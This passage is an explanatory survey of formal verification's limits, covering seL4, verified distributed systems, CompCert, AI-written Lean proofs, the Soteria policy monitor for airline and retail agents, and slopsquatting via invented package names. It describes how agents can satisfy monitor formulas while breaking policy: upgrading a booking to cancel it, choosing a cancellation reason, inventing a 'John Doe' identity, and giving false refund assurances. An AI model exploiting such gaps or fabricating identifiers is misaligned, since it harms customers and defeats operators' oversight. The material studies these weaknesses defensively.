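Programs running on the kernel can make some of the assumptions false. A driver that controls a device with direct memory access can make the device overwrite the kernel, so the project requires developers to verify such drivers. In a row-hammer attack, a program repeats ordinary accesses to some memory cells so intensively that neighboring cells change. Murray and van Oorschot point out that this violates an implicit assumption of the hardware model, that only a write to a cell can change it.

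A proof's assumptions can also restrict how people use the system. seL4's confidentiality proof requires the operator to disable the kernel's delivery of device interrupts, the signals that hardware devices send to the processor. Murray and van Oorschot call this a severe restriction for many users, who must either accept it or run a kernel that the theorem does not cover.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and deployment since 2009. It also reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account, though the code and proofs are public. The signaling channel on ARMv6 does not contradict it, because the fault was in what the hardware model left out.

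### A helicopter under attack

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes work on Boeing's Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional penetration testers working for DARPA, the US defense research agency, broke into the original version and gained enough control to crash it or fly it wherever they liked.

The weak point was the mission computer, which communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. All its software was one large program running on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved this program into a virtual machine on top of seL4. That step improved nothing by itself. They then split the program into parts that could exchange only specified messages, and rewrote the parts for communication, cryptography and mission management as small separate components. They left the camera software on Linux and expected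 it to have vulnerabilities.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. A safety pilot was on board but did not touch the controls.

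Most of the software had no proof. The engineers needed proofs mainly for the isolation between components, because that isolation and a few trusted components, including the mission manager, were enough to keep the camera software from steering the helicopter. Compromised camera software could still send the mission manager false data through the permitted channel, so the manager checks what it receives. The kernel's theorems would not help if the manager followed the camera software's directions without checking them.

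The system's builders reported the test themselves, and they acknowledge that the link between the kernel theorems and the overall security argument is informal. They expect the method to help less when a property depends on large trusted components or when the architecture changes while the system runs.

### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

The seL4 record comes from the project's developers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an outside group's search for faults in three other verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are distributed systems, groups of computers that cooperate over a network, and they keep copies of the same data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi aim to make the group behave like one reliable server even when some machines crash. IronFleet uses MultiPaxos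 and Verdi uses Raft, both protocols for reaching agreement that are notoriously hard to program correctly. Chapar stores values under named keys and guarantees causal consistency, meaning that a reader who can see an effect can also see its cause.

The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and formed hypotheses about what might be wrong. They tested the running systems under random or unusual conditions with a fuzzer, which duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. The developers confirmed all the reported problems but disputed whether one was a bug.

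They found 16 bugs:

- 11 were in the shim layer, the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the clients.
- 3 were in the verification tools.
- 2 were in the specifications.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, but found none. They may have missed some, but when they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. They explain the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems by arguing that a verified component fails only if its programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

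The shim bugs came from ordinary misunderstandings of how computers work. Verdi's server relied on one network read returning a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of it had arrived. When saving its state, the server erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two operations lost data. Another crash came from code that a tool had generated from verified code. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. The function's stack use grew with the length of its input, and it ran out of stack memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. Of the 11 shim bugs, 9 made servers crash or hang.

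All 11 were in Verdi and Chapar. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none. Three systems are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that thinner shim layers have fewer bugs.

### A packet that arrived twice

The fault that the researchers label C1 shows how an environment assumption fails. When a client of Chapar stores a value on one server, that server sends an update to the others. Each update carries a list of the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies the update only after it has applied those. In the terms of Jackson and Zave's scheme:

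- R: a client who reads an effect can also read its cause.
- S: a server applies an update only after everything the update depends on.
- K: the network delivers each update once.

The researchers then built the following case, with clients A, B and C on three different servers:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name "key", then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
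3. Client C's server receives all three updates and applies them correctly.
4. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update, "NA".
5. Everything that this update depends on arrived long ago, so it passes the check, and the server writes "NA" over "Request".
6. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA". It can see the answer but not the question.

The server followed S at every step, but R was false because K was false. Chapar's servers sent their updates by UDP, a network protocol that allows packets to arrive twice, out of order or not at all. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their formal model states, but a user would still have read wrong data.

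Assumption K was easy to check, unlike an assumption about how customers interpret an email, because anyone who knows UDP knows that it can duplicate packets. The developers suggested several repairs. One was to stop using UDP, which could make K true. Another was to model reordering, which would bring more of the network's behavior inside the boundary, where the proof would have to handle it.

### Inputs that break the shim

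Two of the other shim bugs, V2 in Verdi and C3 in Chapar, need only an unusual input from a client rather than an accident like a duplicated packet, so they are closer to the situation of an agent behind an interface.

In V2, Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not escape those inside a client's text. A client could therefore put a line break and a second command in a key's name, and the server would carry out both commands. It then sent two answers where the client expected one, so every later answer was off by one, and a client who asked for the second key received the value of the first.

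The refund gate could fail in the same way. Suppose it approves a $40 payment with a short note and passes the request to the payment service as a line of text. If the note contains a line break followed by another payment, the service might pay both. The gate's counter would fall by only $40 and the invariant would hold, but the shop would lose more than the counter shows. The agent's note would have violated the assumption that the service pays each allowed request once, in the stated amount.

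C3 began when a send failed because the message was too long for a UDP packet. A library function kept the beginning of the message in a buffer and later joined it to the next message. The combined message could be correctly formatted but contain data that no client had sent, and other servers stored it. The library's documentation did not mention that a failed send left data in the buffer.

### Faults in specifications and tools

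The two specification bugs did not make the current systems misbehave, but they would have let a faulty version pass verification. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the part that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. The program still verified, because the specification did not require that protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew this and that their definition of the guarantee did not include the protection. The researchers still count the omission as a bug, because applications generally expect the protection.

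In the other case, a test program for Chapar was supposed to check that a user who sees a post can also see its photo. By mistake, it checked for the post again, inside a branch that ran only when the post was there, so the check could never fail, like the empty rule about tool calls in the PocketFlow trials.

The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, a script that ran the Dafny verifier on IronFleet's files and read its output. If the underlying solver crashed, Dafny printed a summary with no errors, followed by a message about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so it accepted and built any program without a warning, even one that asserted a falsehood. The researchers found this because incompatible library files crashed the solver supplied with IronFleet. In a related bug, Dafny reported success when a user interrupted it. None of these faults was in the part of the verifier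 that reasons about proofs.

### CompCert and its remaining trust

CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output does what the source code does, shows a similar pattern. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C code. They found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert by Fonseca and colleagues' count. Every other compiler had errors in its middle stages, but the researchers found none there in CompCert. After about six years of processor time, they had also found no case in which CompCert's development version produced wrong code.

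*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what CompCert's users still have to trust. The developers wrote most of the compiler in the proof assistant Coq. They use a tool to translate that part into the programming language OCaml and combine the result with some handwritten OCaml code. In Coq, a function always returns the same result for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé prove in Coq that a program which calls a function twice on the same input and compares the results always answers "true". When they connect the function to OCaml code that counts its own calls, the program answers "false", because the theorem holds only if the OCaml code also returns the same result for the same input.

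Coq itself has averaged one critical bug a year, according to one paper. One argument for not worrying much is that a developer would have to trigger such a bug by accident, in a way that looked innocent to reviewers and escaped all testing. This argument is plausible for CompCert, whose developers want a correct compiler. It is weaker when a program writes the proof and gets a reward whenever the checker accepts it.

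### Programs that AI agents wrote and proved

AI agents now write both programs and their proofs. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean proof assistant, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the widely used compression library zlib into Lean and proved the result correct. The theorem it presents is that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, up to a size limit. This is a strong guarantee for files that the library itself compressed, but it does not cover files constructed by an attacker.

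*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on kirancodes.me, describes how the blog's author removed the proofs and documentation from this library and asked a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing trials and found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it found two faults outside the proofs. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems. The reader did not check the size stated in a file, so a 156-byte file with an enormous stated size could crash the program.

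The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program runs on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit computer, a sum that passes 2⁶⁴ − 1 starts again from zero, so for the largest possible n the result is 23. The runtime then reserves too little memory, and the program may write far more data than fits. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date, and every Lean program that handles byte arrays used the faulty function.

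Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build programs that check the answers of automated solvers. The agents proved that a checker accepts an answer only if the answer is right. Philipp tested an early version by planting errors, one of which swapped the commands that end the program with success or failure. The altered checker passed verification but printed "verified" for every answer it rejected. Its decision was still correct, but the proof did not cover the line that reported it. He fixed this by requiring a proof of correctness before the program can call the function that prints "verified". The few instructions inside that function still have to be trusted.

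Philipp also found that five solvers, including Z3, could wrongly report that a problem has no solution, and that three proof checkers had soundness defects. Dafny relies on Z3, so the PocketFlow proof does too. PocketFlow's Python version also depends on Dafny's compiler, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns that a compiler that silently produces wrong code defeats both code review and verification. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short bogus proof that all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 appeared to accept. The Lean developers have since fixed the bug.

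Specifications cause problems here too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved, and identifies the largest remaining risk as a specification that does not match the published standard. Standard test data and human reviewers caught errors that the proofs had missed. *Pre-QED* (2026) warns that when agents prove open-source libraries correct, their theorems may cover only one sequence of calls to a library, even though the library is labeled "verified" for all of them. Philipp's system prevents agents from changing a specification after reviewers have approved it, but he notes that reviewers can approve a wrong one.

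### How much the thin layer matters

The location of these faults is encouraging for anyone who wants to put an agent behind an interface. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that the components where they found bugs typically have only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. Testers can concentrate on these lines and leave the proved code alone. The researchers' test suite, built on this principle, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It uses the fuzzer to test the shim layer, deliberate errors to test the specifications, and programs that ought to fail to test the verifier. The assumptions behind the bugs concerned packets, disks, buffers and error messages rather than what people believe or how markets behave, and engineers could settle them by reading manuals and running experiments.

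Errors in the same few hundred lines broke the guarantee. C1 violated causal consistency, which Chapar's developers had proved, and NuBuild's error meant that no verification result from the tool could be relied on until someone fixed it.

Configuration is also part of this layer. The seL4 integrity theorem applies only if the system's designers have not given isolated programs write access to one another. seL4's developers built a verified initializer to help people set up the system correctly. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI evaluations it had believed were isolated had reached real outside systems because of a misconfiguration.

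Unlike the network that duplicated Chapar's packet, an agent can also search for inputs that break the shim. Fonseca's team needed eight months of expert work to find the bugs it reported, whereas the Claude agent found the runtime fault in Lean over a weekend, without being told that the library had proofs. An agent behind an interface could run the same kind of search if it had a copy of the surrounding code. The operator could also run it before deployment and again whenever a more capable model becomes available, and would need to search only the unproved parts.

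## Airline and retail agents held to written policies

The guarantees described so far concern things that computers define exactly, such as file paths, memory and network packets. A company that uses an agent for customer service also has business rules, for example that nobody may cancel a booking after the passenger has flown part of it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules like this at the action interface. The agent reads and changes bookings or orders through a fixed set of tools, and a monitor checks every tool call against formulas that express the company's written policy.

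### A cancellation rule as a formula

Soteria's rules come in two forms. A tool contract states what a tool needs before a call and what it guarantees afterwards. A payment tool, for instance, may need a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number in return. Policy rules concern the whole trace, which is the list of all tool calls in a run with their arguments and results. The rule about flown trips is:

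∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

In words, every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call c′ that checked the same reservation for flown flights and found none. The symbol ≺ means "comes before". The booking software in the test cancels any reservation on request, so nothing else enforces the policy.

A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the policy document and the tool descriptions. The researchers then go through the policy clause by clause to check that each rule about changing data has at least one formula, provided a formula over tool calls can express it. This took them a few hours for each domain and produced 24 formulas for an airline, 33 for a retailer and 41 for a mixed set of office and programming tools.

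### Checking a plan before it runs

Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan, a small program whose steps are tool calls and whose branches depend on their results. Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, and the policy allows this within 24 hours of booking. The planner's first attempt looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, cancels if the number is at most 24 and refuses otherwise. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, the verifier that checked the PocketFlow proof, which then tests it in three ways:

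- **Contracts.** Every call meets the needs of its tool.
- **Progress.** Every step is reachable, and at every branch some condition holds. Here "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover all numbers, so the plan cannot get stuck.
- **Policy.** Every path through the plan satisfies every formula.

To test the policy, the Dafny encoding keeps a log of each type of call. On the path that cancels RES123, the cancellation log has one entry and the log of flown checks is empty, so Dafny rejects the plan for lacking an earlier check. The planner receives the rule that failed and tries again, up to eight times. The new plan has to branch on the check's result and refuse if the passenger has flown. Adding a check and ignoring the result would fail verification, because the check might return false.

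Long plans often fail, so the planner can also call sub-plans, which are pre-verified procedures for standard jobs such as cancelling. Each sub-plan has a contract, as each tool does, and the verifier relies on that contract without rechecking the sub-plan's steps. In a trial with one model, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them.

### The monitor

The language model may not follow a verified plan, and some plans never pass verification, so Soteria puts a monitor in front of the tools. The monitor adds each proposed call to the trace so far, evaluates the formulas, and blocks the call if any formula would be false. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 before checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent makes the check, tries again and succeeds. The plan helps the agent recover by showing the remaining steps.

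The monitor's protection, like the PocketFlow theorem, does not depend on what the language model outputs. But He and colleagues report no proof of the monitor's code, so that code is part of the trusted base, along with the contracts. If a tool returns something its contract excludes, Soteria stops the run, because the plan was verified on the assumption that the contract held.

Blocking calls cannot enforce every rule. One formula for office tools requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and an agent breaks this rule by omitting the read. For such rules, Soteria verifies that every successful path in the plan contains the required call, and checks for missing calls when the task ends.

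### What 100% conformance measures

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, where a second language model plays the customer. The others come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. A task succeeds if the data end up as intended and the run breaks no formula. They compared Soteria with an agent given the policy in its instructions, an agent with a language model judging each call, and two agents with other rule-checking monitors. The table gives the success rate with Soteria, followed in brackets by the best rate among the other four.

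| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60% (50%) | 35% (20%) | 12% (2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% (36%) | 46% (39%) | 16% (2%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% (30%) | 56% (32%) | 9% (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% (56%) | 90% (46%) | 19% (12%) |

Conformance, the share of runs that broke no formula, was 100% with Soteria for every model and benchmark, and at most 93% with its rivals. But the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that define conformance, so for any rule that blocking can enforce, a lower figure would mean a bug in the monitor. The 100% therefore shows that the monitor works, but not whether the agents followed the airline's policy. Without the monitor, conformance on the airline tasks was 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and 58% for Gemini 3 Flash, even with verified plans and sub-plans.

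The success rates are more informative. On airline and retail tasks, Soteria's agents completed at least as many tasks as any rival, even counting tasks the rivals completed with violations. This supports the claim by He and colleagues that safety and usefulness need not conflict. The Toolathlon results are less favorable. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 30% of those tasks, but only 12% without breaking a formula. With Soteria it completed 19%. Haiku completed 21% with one of the rival monitors and 9% with Soteria. Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how much one values rules such as requiring the agent to read a file back.

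The results in the table also come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget of three planning retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best rival 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected formulas that misstated the policy and added missing ones. These changes were sensible, but they mean that the team scored the runs against rules it had adjusted after seeing results. They also show that the clause-by-clause review had missed errors. New tasks might reveal more, but the paper reports no such test.

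A conformant run can still produce the wrong result. With GPT-5.4-mini, 74 of the 114 retail runs ended with the wrong data without violating any formula. An agent conforms even if it refuses a valid request or cancels the wrong one of a customer's pending orders.

### Formulas that allow what the policy forbids

He and colleagues print all 98 formulas in abbreviated form, so a reader can compare them with the policies. Some are looser than the rules they represent. The airline compensates each passenger $100 for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires only that an earlier status check returned "cancelled" or "delayed". An agent could therefore give a family of four $400 for a delayed flight when the policy allows $200.

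The formula for cancellations accepts any booking with travel insurance. In the paper's example plan, insurance counts only if the customer's reason is illness or bad weather. Engineers could add this condition to the formula, but the agent fills in the reason from the conversation, so it could write "health" to get a cancellation through.

A run by an agent without guardrails raises the same difficulty. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which the policy always allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled both. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit, and they fault the agent for skipping the check for flown flights. Soteria's monitor would have required that check, but none of the 24 formulas forbids the upgrade. An agent could check for flown flights, pay for the upgrade with a card on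 the customer's profile, look the reservation up again and cancel it without violating any formula.

A rule is weaker if the agent can change the facts it tests. An agent cannot change whether a passenger has flown, but it can change the cabin class and choose the reason for cancelling. An engineer can find such weaknesses by listing the fields each formula reads and the tools that write to them.

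### What the trace leaves out

The formulas cover only rules about tool calls, so the conversation between the agent and the customer is outside the system boundary. An agent violates no formula if it tells a customer "your refund is on its way" without requesting a refund, or if it turns down a valid request and gives a false reason.

Soteria's airline and retail formulas also leave out the rule that an agent must summarize an irreversible transaction and get the customer's explicit agreement before carrying it out, because that agreement arrives as text from the customer and not as the result of a tool call. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on τ-bench, an earlier benchmark with the same two settings, and counts breaking this rule as a violation.

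Another case from the study shows that a formula about identity may establish little. A customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details. The agent, which had no guardrail, looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345. The database accepted the lookup, the agent continued the task, and the benchmark gave it full marks. Soteria's printed rule for retail authentication requires only that a lookup by email, or by name and postal code, come before the change, so the John Doe lookup satisfies it.

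Sah and colleagues propose a "strict grounding gate", ordinary code that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. For names and postal codes, the gate would also have to search the customer's messages. The agent could then no longer invent an identity, but a customer could still give someone else's.

The database may also be wrong. The monitor requires a check for flown flights, which relies on the airline's record. If the record is an hour behind, the check can return "none flown" while the passenger is in the air. Soteria's test of the result against the contract may not catch this, because "none flown" is a valid answer. The problem cannot arise in the benchmark, where no flights exist outside the database and the database determines the score. An airline could test whether its records are accurate by comparing them with boarding data.

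### Blocking unsafe actions without finishing the task

A monitor that blocks bad calls may leave an agent unable to do its job properly. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that on τ-bench, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They call this the most consequential single-study result in the field. It comes from a study by Sah and colleagues, and the details of that study change what the numbers mean.

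That study used a prompted language model, rather than a formal monitor, to block actions. The same small model planned, proposed and judged the actions. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, which happened in under 1.5% of the runs with a judge. The 94% is the share of noncompliant proposals that the judge caught for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on retail tasks. The paper also reports made-up or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail runs, which is hard to reconcile with such a high catch rate.

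The rate of safe success was already close to zero before anyone blocked anything:

| Model and domain | No judge | Judge with the written policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues summarize the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the safe success rate, but no row of the table shows a reduction. They also attribute the result to agents searching for other unsafe routes after being blocked. Yet the John Doe lookup came from an agent that had not been blocked, and more than 95% of the judge's series of rejections consisted of a single rejection. Sah and colleagues' own explanation is that the judges could identify violations but the agents could rarely work out a permitted alternative. They did find that agents with a judge used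 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The survey rates the certainty of this finding "Very Low" on GRADE, a scale from medical research, because the result comes from a single study, a narrow domain and one benchmark configuration. The rating means that the reported figure probably differs substantially from the true one. Seven of the survey's nine main claims have the same rating. The survey starts each claim at "High", which is generous because GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "Low".

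Other evidence in the survey suggests the opposite. Agent-C steers the model while it writes a tool call, so that a permitted call replaces a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Soteria's plans similarly give a blocked agent something permitted to do next. Blocking therefore seems to do little harm to an agent that has a workable alternative. The low rates in the τ-bench study mostly reflect two small models that could seldom do these tasks by the rules even without blocking.

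### Errors in translating policies

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. They also cite a benchmark on which language models produced correct formal translations only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. That benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), tests whether models can turn short descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for giving planning programs a starting state and a goal. The problems come from three toy worlds, in which a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles.

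A planning problem can have many equivalent formal descriptions, so Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm that decides whether two descriptions represent the same problem. GPT-4o wrote valid descriptions in the planning language PDDL in 96.1% of cases, and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% matched the problem in the text. When a description was solvable but didn't match, a planning program could produce a correct plan for the wrong problem. The 34.2% figure is for a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after further training on such examples.

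These figures are weak evidence about current models, because they date from 2024 and many of the errors came from one mistake, declaring types for objects in worlds whose definitions have no types. The survey also rates this claim "Very Low". The gap between valid and correct output matters more than the exact percentages, because the usual automatic checks detect only invalid output. Formal statements in mathematics have the same weakness.

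Soteria used newer language models and human review. The model's draft was good enough for people to finish the job in hours, but some wrong formulas went unnoticed until the results revealed them. No equivalence algorithm could have caught these errors, because there was no correct formal version of the airline's policy to compare the formulas with.

### Deriving the rules from harms

He and colleagues start from a policy document, so no formula covers harms that its writers did not consider. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harms instead. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and car safety for finding dangerous interactions between parts that each work correctly.

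One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change an event and send email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when she has a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting and tells the participants why, which reveals her treatment to Bob even though every tool works correctly and there is no attacker.

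The analysis begins with the people the agent affects, here the user and the others at her meetings. The analyst lists what each person values and how it could be lost. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Bob wants timely notice, so another is learning too late that the meeting has moved. The analyst then asks which of the agent's actions could cause each loss and writes requirements to prevent them. Here, notifications must contain only essential details, and everyone attending must hear promptly of a change.

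Requirements in this form still depend on judgment about content, so Doshi and colleagues refine them into rules about data and tool calls:

- Only the people attending an event may see its details. The same limit, or a stricter one, applies to anything derived from those details, and no email may carry information that its recipient is not allowed to see.
- Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

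A conventional safeguard would use another language model to judge whether an email is sensitive, and that model might not recognize the appointment's title as medical. Under the privacy rule, what counts as private depends only on the list of attendees, which the calendar already stores. When the rules don't settle a case, such as whether to include a private detail the user may want to share, the system asks her.

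The privacy rule is hard to enforce because once the language model has read the appointment's title, anything it writes afterwards might derive from it. If the system treats all later text as private, it blocks every email, including the one that tells Bob about the new time. If it instead estimates which words the title influenced, the guarantee depends on the estimate. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. They also mention a stricter option, forbidding email after the agent has listed the calendar. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict, so it could not then follow the rule about notifying attendees.

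The rules also depend on labels that mark which data are private and which tools send data out. Doshi and colleagues want tool providers to supply these labels. A company can vouch for the labels on its own tools, but on an open market someone would have to certify them. The agent's outputs cannot falsify a label unless the agent can edit it.

Their evidence is preliminary. They built a small formal model in Alloy, a tool that searches all runs up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and runs that rescheduled a meeting and notified people were still possible. They plan to build software that enforces the rules on a real agent.

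The same analysis of the airline agent would cover people whom a cancellation policy can easily overlook, such as the other passengers on a group booking, who might learn at the airport that one of them had cancelled it. A formula could require a message to each of them after every cancellation. The analysis would also list the loss suffered by a customer who wrongly expects a refund. Tool-call rules can prevent this only if the agent is limited to fixed sentences about refunds, as in the shop example. For high-stakes uses, Doshi and colleagues accept that it may be right to give an agent very little autonomy, or not to use one.

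## Package names in generated code: effects through other software

Soteria's monitor checks a tool call just before it takes effect. But much of a coding agent's work is writing files, which do nothing until another program reads them, perhaps weeks later and on someone else's computer.

A list of software packages is a simple example. A package is reusable code that programmers publish on a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A developer names the packages a project needs in an install command or a dependency file. An installer such as pip then looks up each name in the registry and downloads whatever code is registered under it. Installation alone can run some of that code.

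Language models sometimes write the name of a package that does not exist. At first this is harmless, because the installer finds nothing and reports an error. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. If someone registers the name and uploads malicious code, the same line installs that code from then on. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

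### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (*We Have a Package for You!*, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) gave 16 models a large set of Python and JavaScript coding questions and collected 576,000 code samples. They took package names from the install commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages were needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were in neither language's package registry, amounting to 205,474 distinct invented names.

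To test whether the invented names were random errors, they also took 500 questions that had produced one and asked each question ten more times. The invented name never came back in 39% of cases, but in 43% it came back every time, which gives an attacker a predictable target.

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November:

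| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 | 5 |
| Answers | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Lowest rate of invented names | 3.59% | 3.63% |
| Commercial models | 5.2% on average | 3.63% to 5.02% |
| Open models | 21.7% on average | 4.80% (one model) |
| Language with more invented names | JavaScript | Python |

The large gap between open and commercial models has disappeared at the frontier, but the best rate has not improved. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists. The newer models may also have seen the questions in training, which would lower their rates. Churilov asked each question once, so the study gives no new figure for how often a model repeats an invented name. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one registration could reach users of several companies' models, though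 the registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these names.

Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured a package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small, and 11.5% when the models could use retrieved package information. Churilov did not test agents that can look names up. On 100 tasks in TrendAI's *slopsquatting when ai agents hallucinate malicious packages*, coding agents with live web search invented about half as many package names as models alone.

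### A valid file and a changing registry

Engineers could prove that every dependency file an agent writes is valid, with a correctly formed package name and perhaps a version number on each line. Like the PocketFlow theorem, this could hold for every possible model output. But it would not establish what the installer will download. An invented name can be correctly formed, and the file can sit in a project for months before anyone registers the name. Somebody later registered a few of the names that Churilov found and never published, after a median delay of 89 days.

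A stricter specification would require every name to exist in the registry, but existence is weak evidence that a package is the right one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives a harmless example. A model asked for a Python tool that extracts tables from PDF files may suggest "tabula". That package exists, but it formats text tables, doesn't handle PDFs and was last released in 2012. The developer wanted "tabula-py". In tests of small local models, *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the invented names already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages.

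The requirement is that the installer sets up the code the project needs and nothing harmful. To derive this from a valid file, K must include the assumption that the registry will return suitable code for every name when the installer runs. A developer can check this on a given day by reading the packages, but what the registry returns may change the next day. Because the requirement depends on what the registry will contain later, it fails Jackson and Zave's third test, and the interface cannot enforce it.

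Security engineers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use". It can also occur within a single run, when something changes a file after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 66 tasks for such cases. Its three defenses together reduced the share of runs with this vulnerability only from 12% to 8%.

A dependency file also leaves out much of what the installer downloads, because packages depend on other packages. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) therefore compares three sets: the packages an agent declares, those the installer installs, and those the code needs to run. A specification of the file describes only the declared packages.

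### Outputs that invite a registration

The agent's own outputs can make the assumption about the registry false. A person who learns which package names models invent can register one for that reason, whereas the network duplicated Chapar's packet by accident.

Invented names also spread. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) describes how a model apparently blended two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift". The name appeared in AI-written instructions for agents, which were copied into 237 GitHub repositories. A researcher then registered the name to keep attackers from taking it, and downloads followed. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* recounts an earlier experiment in which a researcher published an empty package under a name that models kept inventing. The package had more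 than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the install command into the documentation of one of its projects. These downloads show that invented names reach real installers, but not how many people were involved.

Attackers seem to exploit this rarely so far. Of 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 were registered within about six months. One of these packages contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. Part of the list had become public by mistake, so Churilov could compare published and unpublished names. Publication had no detectable effect, but the groups were so small that the study could have detected only a large rise, from 1% to about 10.5%.

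These low rates are reassuring for a developer who uses an ordinary model today, but they do not support a proof that must hold for every output, because a single output could name a malicious package. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

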